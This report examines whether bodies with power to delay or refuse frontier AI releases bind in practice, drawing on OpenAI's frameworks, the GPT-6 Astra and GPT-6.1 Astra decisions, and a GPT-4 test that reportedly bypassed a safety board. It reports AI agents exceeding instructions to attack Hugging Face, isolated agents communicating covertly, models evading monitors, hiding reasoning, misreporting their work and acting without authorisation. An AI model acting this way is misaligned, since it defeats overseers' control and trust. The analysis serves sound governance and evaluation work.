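# Binding deployment criteria: can a body with power to delay or refuse an AI release work in practice?

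## What a release decision is and who normally makes it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who outside the company, if anyone, may use a model and under what restrictions. For most software, this is an ordinary business judgement. But since 2023, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have published conditions that their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, must meet before release. They did this because they think a sufficiently capable model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computer systems on its own.

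A written condition of this kind is called a release criterion, and a developer's policy setting out its criteria is called a safety framework. Companies use their own names for these frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can amend it, so the practical question is whether failing the criteria would actually stop a model's release.

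### One model's path to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI delayed the release and described the process leading up to it in some detail. Nearly all of the numbers come from OpenAI.

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of data, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process rewards the better attempts. Training produces intermediate versions, or checkpoints, that staff can run and test, so somebody can stop a model before there is a product to release by pausing its training. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training, including some of Astra's,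 for two weeks while it hardened its infrastructure. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

Testing starts during training and continues after it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a dangerous-capability evaluation measures an ability that could cause serious harm. Testers try to find the most the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. They begin with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires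 stronger protection, and OpenAI has two in each area of risk, High and Critical. If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can add slower work such as expert attack exercises or laboratory studies.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 7 August, while testing continued, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could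 not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, more than three weeks after the pause.

Once a model nears or crosses a threshold, developers turn to safeguards, the measures that reduce its risk. They train some into the model, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests. They also filter requests, monitor accounts, limit who gets access, and secure the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Safeguards need their own tests. OpenAI reports that in one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation where the assigned task was too hard and the model had an opportunity to attack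 the surrounding security systems, Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

These are comparisons with an older model, and OpenAI did not publish a pass mark beside them, so an outsider cannot tell what refusal rate would have blocked Astra's release. The results were also mixed, so someone had to weigh them and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, states that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

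Employees usually get a model before outsiders do. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not a public release follows. It carries its own risks, since a model that writes code for its developer has access to the developer's systems. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, monitored all use of the model with tools, and had the monitoring system page people who could stop a job. It also introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model stays within what its developers intend and which the model must pass before wider internal use. OpenAI then restricted use of the model for a period before making it more broadly available to staff as a coding agent.

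External release came in steps as well. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A release decision can therefore result in a limited release, rather than full release or refusal. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also tighten access later or withdraw the model, but it loses that option if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

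By November OpenAI had turned this sequence into a general scheme. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. OpenAI also reports that it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a given deployment is acceptably safe. A safety case differs from a set of test results because the people who want to deploy must persuade a reviewer, who can reject the argument for a missing step even if no test has found a danger.

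### Who decides

Unless some rule provides otherwise, a company's executives decide what it releases. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 describes such an arrangement. Staff compile a report on the model's capabilities and, where safeguards are needed, a second report on the safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and can also decide without them, so the group cannot, in the framework's word, "filibuster". The board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee these decisions, can demand information and reverse a decision.

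In this report, a release body is any committee, officer or agency with power to delay or refuse a deployment, and a hold is a decision to do so. By that definition, the Safety Advisory Group is not a release body, although it does most of the examining. OpenAI's leadership and board are both release bodies, but if the board does nothing, the release goes ahead. To reverse a decision, directors must learn of it, disagree with it and act, possibly when the model is already in use.

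Under an approval right, deployment may not go ahead until the release body agrees. If the body is slow, divided or short of information, deployment waits, whereas under a power of reversal it would go ahead. Two companies whose committees have the same members and the same reports could therefore get opposite results.

### Where the frameworks came from

The practice is older than the published policies. Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and builds products on its models, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, and the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. Microsoft told the British government in October 2023 that the companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in products, and that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had been through the process. Teams prepared written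 records for the board of how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each model as part of a finished product. Microsoft described this as a review process and did not state whether the board could refuse a release.

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. Its policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, with stricter protections at each higher level, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models but could not meet the safety requirements for them. It defined only its current level and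 the next one, and promised to define the level after that by the time it needed to.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023). It rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed the company to deploy only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Leadership was the "default decision-maker" and the board could overrule it. The Straits Times noted that the rules came after the previous board briefly removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which had drawn attention to the balance of power between directors and executives. The 2025 version changed the ratings and much else, but kept the same balance of power, including the sentence about filibusters.

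In May 2024 Microsoft and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul, turning what had been the practice of a few firms into an industry promise. Companies have kept revising their own policies. Anthropic published what it called a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, according to the version history copied on Longterm Wiki, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a rewrite too. The law has also begun to address these practices, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to align its own with a Californian transparency statute and a European code of practice. Around the beginning of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards under which a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards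 each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play.

### The five parts of a binding arrangement

Three years of frameworks contain a good deal about criteria and tests. But for a criterion to bind anyone, someone must also apply it and a result must follow. It helps to check any policy for five separate parts. OpenAI's 2025 framework has something on each.

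| Part | What it settles | In the 2025 framework of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The written condition for deployment | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Evidence | Which results count, and how | Tests with indicative scores fixed in advance, plus holistic judgement |
| Decider | Who rules on whether the model meets the criterion | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice |
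| Consequence | What happens if it does not | No deployment; for a model at the Critical level, also a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Override | Who can set the ruling aside | The board |

The second row is weaker than it looks. Precommitted evidence strictly means test results whose kind, threshold and consequence someone fixed before the results were known. OpenAI fixes the kind of test and an indicative score, but not the consequence. Crossing that score leads to a discussion in the advisory group, which may conclude either way. This is reasonable, since a test can be faulty, and a rigid rule would then stop a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. But it also gives the people who apply the criterion discretion when they most want it.

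The last row has a different problem. An override is, strictly, a decision by someone else to deploy despite a hold, but OpenAI's advisory group can only give advice. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive deploys anyway, that is an ordinary use of the chief executive's power, not an override. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, let employees ask for a summary, and publish its own reasons for major deployments. It does not promise to tell the public when leadership has gone against the group's advice.

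In the Astra case, leadership itself stopped the work, at least in part and for some weeks. A harder case arises when the people who examined a model want to hold it back and leadership wants to release it. Under the 2025 framework, leadership's decision stands unless the board intervenes.

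## Why safety criteria alone do not settle a release

A written criterion is not enough to stop an unsafe model, because someone has to apply it and someone else may ship the model anyway. Nor is a written criterion necessary, since people with the power to hold a release can do so over a danger that no document mentions. Both points are nearly trivial as logic, but how much they matter in practice is harder to say. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is relevant to the first point and OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the second, though neither case is clear-cut.

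### The India test and the GPT-4 approvals

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that Microsoft had apparently bypassed the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI. According to the article, which the NZ Herald republished, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

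This was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. That is a little odd, since Microsoft had told the British government that the board's processes dated from 2021. In February 2023 the company had told Semafor that its Indian tests of a chat feature began in late 2020 and used "earlier models", but the tests could have switched models later. Nobody seriously disputes that the chatbot was in public use in India before its launch. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found evidence of a public test there in November 2022, with similar misbehaviour. The dispute is over which model the chatbot used, and whether Microsoft needed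 permission to use it.

Later reporting has mostly contradicted the denial. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to a summary of the excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that an employee told an independent director about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

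A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz followed in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes it as reporting private doubts about Altman among people close to him. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the part about the GPT-4 test in India. According to that summary, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley was the director who found out informally, and Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

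Madhyamam Online also reports that, after the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If this one outlet's account is right, Shaw's denial was wrong about the model, though Microsoft could still dispute whether a limited test needed the board's approval. It is also unclear what Altman knew and when. Hagey faults him for not passing the news on, while Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time.

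If the reports are accurate, the board apparently never got to apply a criterion, so this was not a case of a model being released after failing one. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could combine them without the board's involvement, and the board did not know there was anything to review. A more precise threshold or a better evaluation would have made no difference. Once the board learned of Microsoft's test, it either lacked the power to stop the wider rollout or chose not to use it, and nobody has reported which.

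OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors could overrule management, but a director who believes the reviewers have approved a feature has no reason to ask about it. A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department saw no need for a joint board review, but the company's head lawyer said he had given no such advice. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi argues that skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself, but objects to Altman's reported claim about the legal advice.

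These accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with Altman. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board and "in some cases outright lying" to it, as Fortune (2024) reported. A law firm's review, which Fortune (2024) covered that March, concluded that Altman's brief removal in November 2023 did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, so it should not be read as a fight over a dangerous model. That finding is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can be misled about which features have passed review and still fire the chief executive for other reasons.

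### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not release the model. Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model sometimes turned to external tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

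The model had, however, become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model gives up before the task is complete. Jain described a trade-off in which users want an agent that pushes through obstacles, but some of those obstacles are limits the users have set. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression. It gave no failure rates or pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was slightly or much worse than the model already on sale.

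OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a published threshold. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern capability, while Jain's reasons for withholding the model concerned its conduct. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the Critical level in cybersecurity applied to the earlier GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI released, with restrictions, a model that it had publicly placed above its highest threshold, and then withheld the successor without citing a threshold.

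OpenAI's decision shows that a company can hold a model without pointing to a published criterion. It is much weaker evidence that people can do without any written standard, because "the bar" may well have been a criterion that OpenAI keeps to itself. OpenAI already had alignment evaluations that could block internal use, and it could have had similar ones for release. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, took the news to mean that the model had missed a "safety threshold". Fazl Barez of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

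OpenAI did not say who decided to delay GPT-6.1. Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the concerns came from the company's researchers. Under the 2025 framework, Altman or someone he had designated presumably made the decision. The board's safety committee may also have been involved. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview the year before that it could request delays until certain mitigations were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so (Fortune, 2025). Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to release GPT-6.1 and lost the argument, so the case shows only that leadership can stop a release when it agrees with its safety staff.

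The timing also made the decision easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model known for exceeding its authorisation would have been awkward. The decision also had drawbacks, which Jackson (2026) describes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. Jackson answers the suspicion that the decision was a publicity exercise by pointing out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of model safety. He gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but still thinks that no private company should be making the decision.

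News outlets disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it may face a harder decision when one of those versions is nearly good enough and a competitor has just released something better.

### An illustration in numbers

A simple probability model helps separate what a criterion contributes from what depends on the people applying it. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI company.

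P(unsafe release) = p[s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

Here p is the chance that a model is unsafe, s is the chance that the criterion flags an unsafe model, c is the chance that a flag leads to a hold, and d is the chance that the release body stops an unsafe model that the criterion missed. The first term in the square brackets covers unsafe models released despite a flag, and the second covers unsafe models that neither the criterion nor the body catches.

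Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe (p = 0.10) and the criterion flags 80 of them. If the developer acts on only half of those flags, it releases 40 of the flagged models. If the body stops nothing on its own initiative, the 20 unsafe models that the criterion missed are released too. The total is 60 unsafe releases per 1,000 models, or 6.0%.

| Arrangement (p = 0.10 throughout) | s | c | d | Unsafe releases |
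|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all flags lead to a hold | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 6.0% |
| The same, with a better test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.25% |
| The original test, with nearly every flag leading to a hold | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.4% |
| No criterion, alert body | 0 | n/a | 0.80 | 2.0% |
| No criterion, weak body | 0 | n/a | 0.30 | 7.0% |
| Nearly every flag leads to a hold, weak body covers the rest | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.8% |

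Improving the test from s = 0.80 to 0.95 barely reduces the risk, because the developer ignores half of the extra flags. Acting on more of the flags reduces it much more. The comparison in the table is slightly unfair, since c rises by 45 percentage points and s by only 15, but raising c by only 15 points would still lower the risk to 4.8%, below what the better test achieves. Even a perfect test (s = 1) would leave the risk at 5% if the developer still overrode half of its results.

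More generally, a small increase in s changes the risk by p(d − c) times the size of the increase, so a better test reduces risk only if c is larger than d. In other words, a flag has to make a hold more likely than if the body had looked at the same model unaided. If decision-makers discuss a flag but then decide as they would have anyway, the money spent on testing does not reduce risk.

With no criterion, the formula reduces to p(1 − d), so the result depends on how reliably the body acts. An alert body lowers the risk to 2.0%. A weak one leaves it at 7.0%, which is worse than relying on a criterion that the developer ignores half the time. A body working alone matches that criterion at d = 0.4, but nobody can observe d beforehand, and it probably falls when a launch matters most. A criterion can compensate for a low d, as the last row shows. There, the same weak body, backed by a criterion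 that nearly always leads to a hold, does slightly better than the alert body without one.

The India test does poorly under the formula. If a company can deploy without going through the body, c and d are both zero for that deployment, and the risk is p, 10% in this example, however good the test is.

The biggest omission is the wrongful hold, which stops a safe model. Suppose the criterion also flags 180 of the 900 safe models. Acting on half of the flags holds up 90 safe models, and acting on 95% of them holds up 171. Raising c therefore prevents 36 unsafe releases but causes 81 more wrongful holds. That is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 2.25 times as much damage as a wrongful hold. It obviously would if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but people could reasonably disagree about a model that sometimes overstates how much work it has done.

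The formula also treats the four quantities as fixed and independent, which they aren't. If a test raises many false alarms, staff will learn to discount it, and c will fall. A developer that trains a model against the test can lower s without anyone noticing. But a developer that expects a refusal may do more safety work earlier, which lowers p. The formula leaves out partial releases, differences in how bad an unsafe release is, and harm done before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

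### Why write criteria down at all

The best argument against simply appointing good people and letting them judge is that test results arrive when a team has already spent months on a model and somebody has set a launch date. Kokotajlo wrote in his leaving email that he worried the company was "rationalising our actions", and a trade-off like the one Jain described makes that easy to do. Anyone who wanted to ship GPT-6.1 Astra could have argued that its greater persistence made up for its lapses in reporting. A condition fixed in advance, setting a minimum for honest reporting whatever the model scored on persistence, would have ruled out that argument.

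Criteria also help a body defend a refusal. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the formal power to do so but were reluctant to give their reasons. thezvi thinks this was largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their information. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves, resign or watch the executive team quit. Nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board gave in. Firing a chief executive is different from holding back a model, but a body that cancels a launch can expect a similar demand for reasons from people whose pay may depend on the launch. If the model failed a published condition, the body can say so publicly without exposing a source.

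Outsiders can also check a criterion if the developer publishes it with the results. Barez welcomed the GPT-6.1 decision but said people need a way to determine how such decisions are made. The need will be greater when OpenAI offers a successor, because there is no published standard to compare it with. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. A useful criterion would therefore require evidence that the improvement holds on tests the developer did not train against.

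The case for discretion starts from the limits of testing. Barez accepts that no set of tests can reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Baronchelli adds that tests of single agents can miss what happens when many agents interact, since his group's research found that the number of agents can change the outcome. He cites the coordinated activity against Hugging Face as a reason to take this seriously. Criteria written for one model at a time might omit any condition about groups of agents. If the published capability thresholds had been the only permitted grounds for a hold, OpenAI might have had to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite what its researchers had found.

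But the argument from unforeseen dangers supports only discretion to refuse a model that passes, not discretion to release one that fails. A rule can require the body to hold any model that fails a criterion while still allowing it to refuse one that passes. In the formula, this keeps c close to 1 without forcing d down to zero.

Defenders of broader discretion can fairly reply that a faulty test would then block a harmless model. This is a real problem and, judging by the invented figures above, could be a common one. But that does not justify letting the people who want to launch waive the result. They can replace the faulty test and test the model again, with the new pass mark written down before anyone sees the score. OpenAI did part of this with GPT-6 Astra when it built a second test to check the suspect ExploitBench score, and the new result confirmed the danger.

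## Writing criteria that give a clear answer

A pass mark written down in advance is only useful if people who want different answers would still read the result the same way. Suppose a developer wants to prevent a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face. "The model must reliably stay within its authorised scope" sounds like a criterion, but a launch team and its critics could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had met it. A version that settled the matter might read:

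> An outside tester runs the model on 299 tasks that its developer has not seen, with the developer's cyber filters off. The developer does not deploy the model if it attacks a system outside its stated scope in any run, or if the tester cannot finish the runs or establish what happened in them.

### What a criterion has to fix

This invented rule specifies what the tester counts (runs with an out-of-scope attack), the threshold (none in 299), the test conditions, who runs the test, who has to prove what, and what happens if the result is unclear. If the drafters leave one of these open, someone will have to decide it later, probably after seeing the score.

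The same model can pass or fail depending on what the test counts. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. Both measures are reasonable, but a developer that can choose between them after testing could pick the one that favors its model.

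Test conditions matter for a similar reason. A good score for the model without filters can't stand in for a test of the product with them, or the reverse. The right conditions also depend on how the model will be released. Under OpenAI's framework, testers try retraining the model if the company plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them could do the same.

Who runs a test matters most when the developer has trained its model on something similar to the test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of its main tests related to that training. An outside tester with private tasks largely avoids this problem.

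When test results are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides whether a model is released. Suppose the tester can do only 100 runs, and the model misbehaves in none of them. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of producing this result, so the result doesn't show whether the rate is above or below 1%. The release is then delayed if the developer has to prove the model safe, but goes ahead if the release body has to prove it dangerous.

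OpenAI has a clear rule for doubtful cases, though it applies to monitoring the company's own research, not to releases. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that something went wrong, unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

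### What the published frameworks fix

OpenAI's release criteria are much looser than its paging rule. The version of April 2025 has some wording on each of the six points:

| Point | Wording in OpenAI's framework | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Whether the model can do certain things, such as give a "novice" meaningful help in making a known biological threat | How much help is meaningful |
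| Threshold | High and Critical levels, described in words, with "indicative" scores on automated tests | The scores, which the framework does not give |
| Test conditions | Strongest settings, almost no refusals, best available supporting software | How hard testers must try before they stop |
| Who tests | OpenAI, with outside testers "when available and feasible" | When OpenAI must bring in an outsider |
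| Burden of proof | The Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment if it is "confident" in the safeguards | How much confidence is enough |
| Inconclusive result | The group can ask for more tests | Whether deployment waits in the meantime |

One of the thresholds does contain numbers. A model reaches the Critical level in AI self-improvement if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace holds for several months. Outsiders could argue about what counts as a generation, but this is far more definite than "meaningful". However, nobody can confirm that a model has reached the threshold until the acceleration has lasted for months. The framework calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would give an earlier warning but is much vaguer.

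Other companies have similar trouble. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The study came from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and the criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

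The overall scores shouldn't carry much weight, because the study measured a young field against old industries, relied partly on subjective judgement, and credited companies for written commitments whether or not they kept them. The scores by category are more informative. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the best practice among the twelve companies scored 75%. On analysing and evaluating risk, it scored only 39%, so a company that wants to write better thresholds can't simply copy a competitor. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them by a measurable condition.

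Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to set thresholds in pairs. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and if it can't, the company pauses. OpenAI's framework includes a halt on developing Critical models, and Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause, though the company has rewritten that policy since the study. The study found no clear commitment to pausing development in Google DeepMind's framework. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such serious steps.

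OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, parallel Anthropic's policy. The reports ensure that somebody records the evidence, but they do not set a standard for passing.

Some of the vagueness reflects ignorance about how to measure these dangers, and some may be legal caution. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to avoid commitments specific enough to be clearly violated. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for legal compliance, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. However, it omits the promise to stop developing a Critical model, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out.

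### How many clean runs are enough

The figure of 299 in the invented rule comes from a short calculation. If a model fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is p needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n has to be about 3/p. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes exactly 299 clean runs.

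That protects the public fairly well against a model with a failure rate of 1% or more. It is hard on better models. One whose true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time, so the rule would wrongly hold it nearly four times in five. A tester can reduce these wrongful holds by doing more runs and allowing a few failures. Each rule in this table gives a model at the 1% limit roughly the same chance of passing:

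| Rule | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs, no failures | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 runs, at most 1 failure | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 1,950 runs, at most 12 failures | 5% | 82% | over 99% |

With a fixed number of runs, any change that lets more good models through also lets more bad ones through. Only more testing can pass more good models and fewer bad ones. The last rule is statistically the best of the three, but a release body that publishes a criterion permitting up to twelve unauthorised attacks will have to justify it. The body would probably want to investigate each attack anyway.

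Cost should not be much of an obstacle. In one long hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that rate, 299 runs would cost about $128,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. They would take nearly a year and a half if run one after another, but a tester could run many at once.

The bigger difficulty is that runs are seldom independent. Suppose the 299 runs are 23 scenarios with 13 slight variations of each. If the model handles one variation well, it will probably handle the other twelve well too. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With m = 13 and ρ = 0.5, the 299 runs give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the upper bound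 on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 7%.

The runs can also influence each other directly. Not For Private Gain reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Counting those agents as 1,200 separate trials would have been a serious mistake.

Repeating the test weakens it as well. If a developer may submit the same model three times and keep the best result, a model with a 1% failure rate passes 14% of the time instead of 5%. A criterion therefore has to limit the number of attempts, much as medical researchers fix in advance when they may look at the data and stop a trial.

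Even a well-run test of this kind can only rule out common failures. If customers start a million agent runs a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent runs without a failure, on tasks that resemble real use. For rare disasters, a release body has to rely on other arguments, for example that the model has no access to anything it could badly damage.

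### What counts as a hardened target

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework does not define "hardened" or "many".

When OpenAI placed Astra at this level, it cited the model's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system but did not say which condition the model had met. Irregular, an outside tester, seems to have reached a different view of hardened targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in both network attack simulations and vulnerability research, but only 52% in evading detection, and no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if OpenAI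 and Irregular meant different things by "hardened".

AISI added another meaning on 1 December, when it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automated protection on its machines, separate administrative workstations and encrypted or signed internal traffic. But it had no human defenders, AISI had turned off a standard protection for stored passwords, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

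AISI's description is close to what the framework needs. A threshold could list the defences that make a target hardened, including how recent its security updates are and whether anyone is monitoring it, and replace "many" with a number. The list would go out of date, so someone would have to revise it on a schedule.

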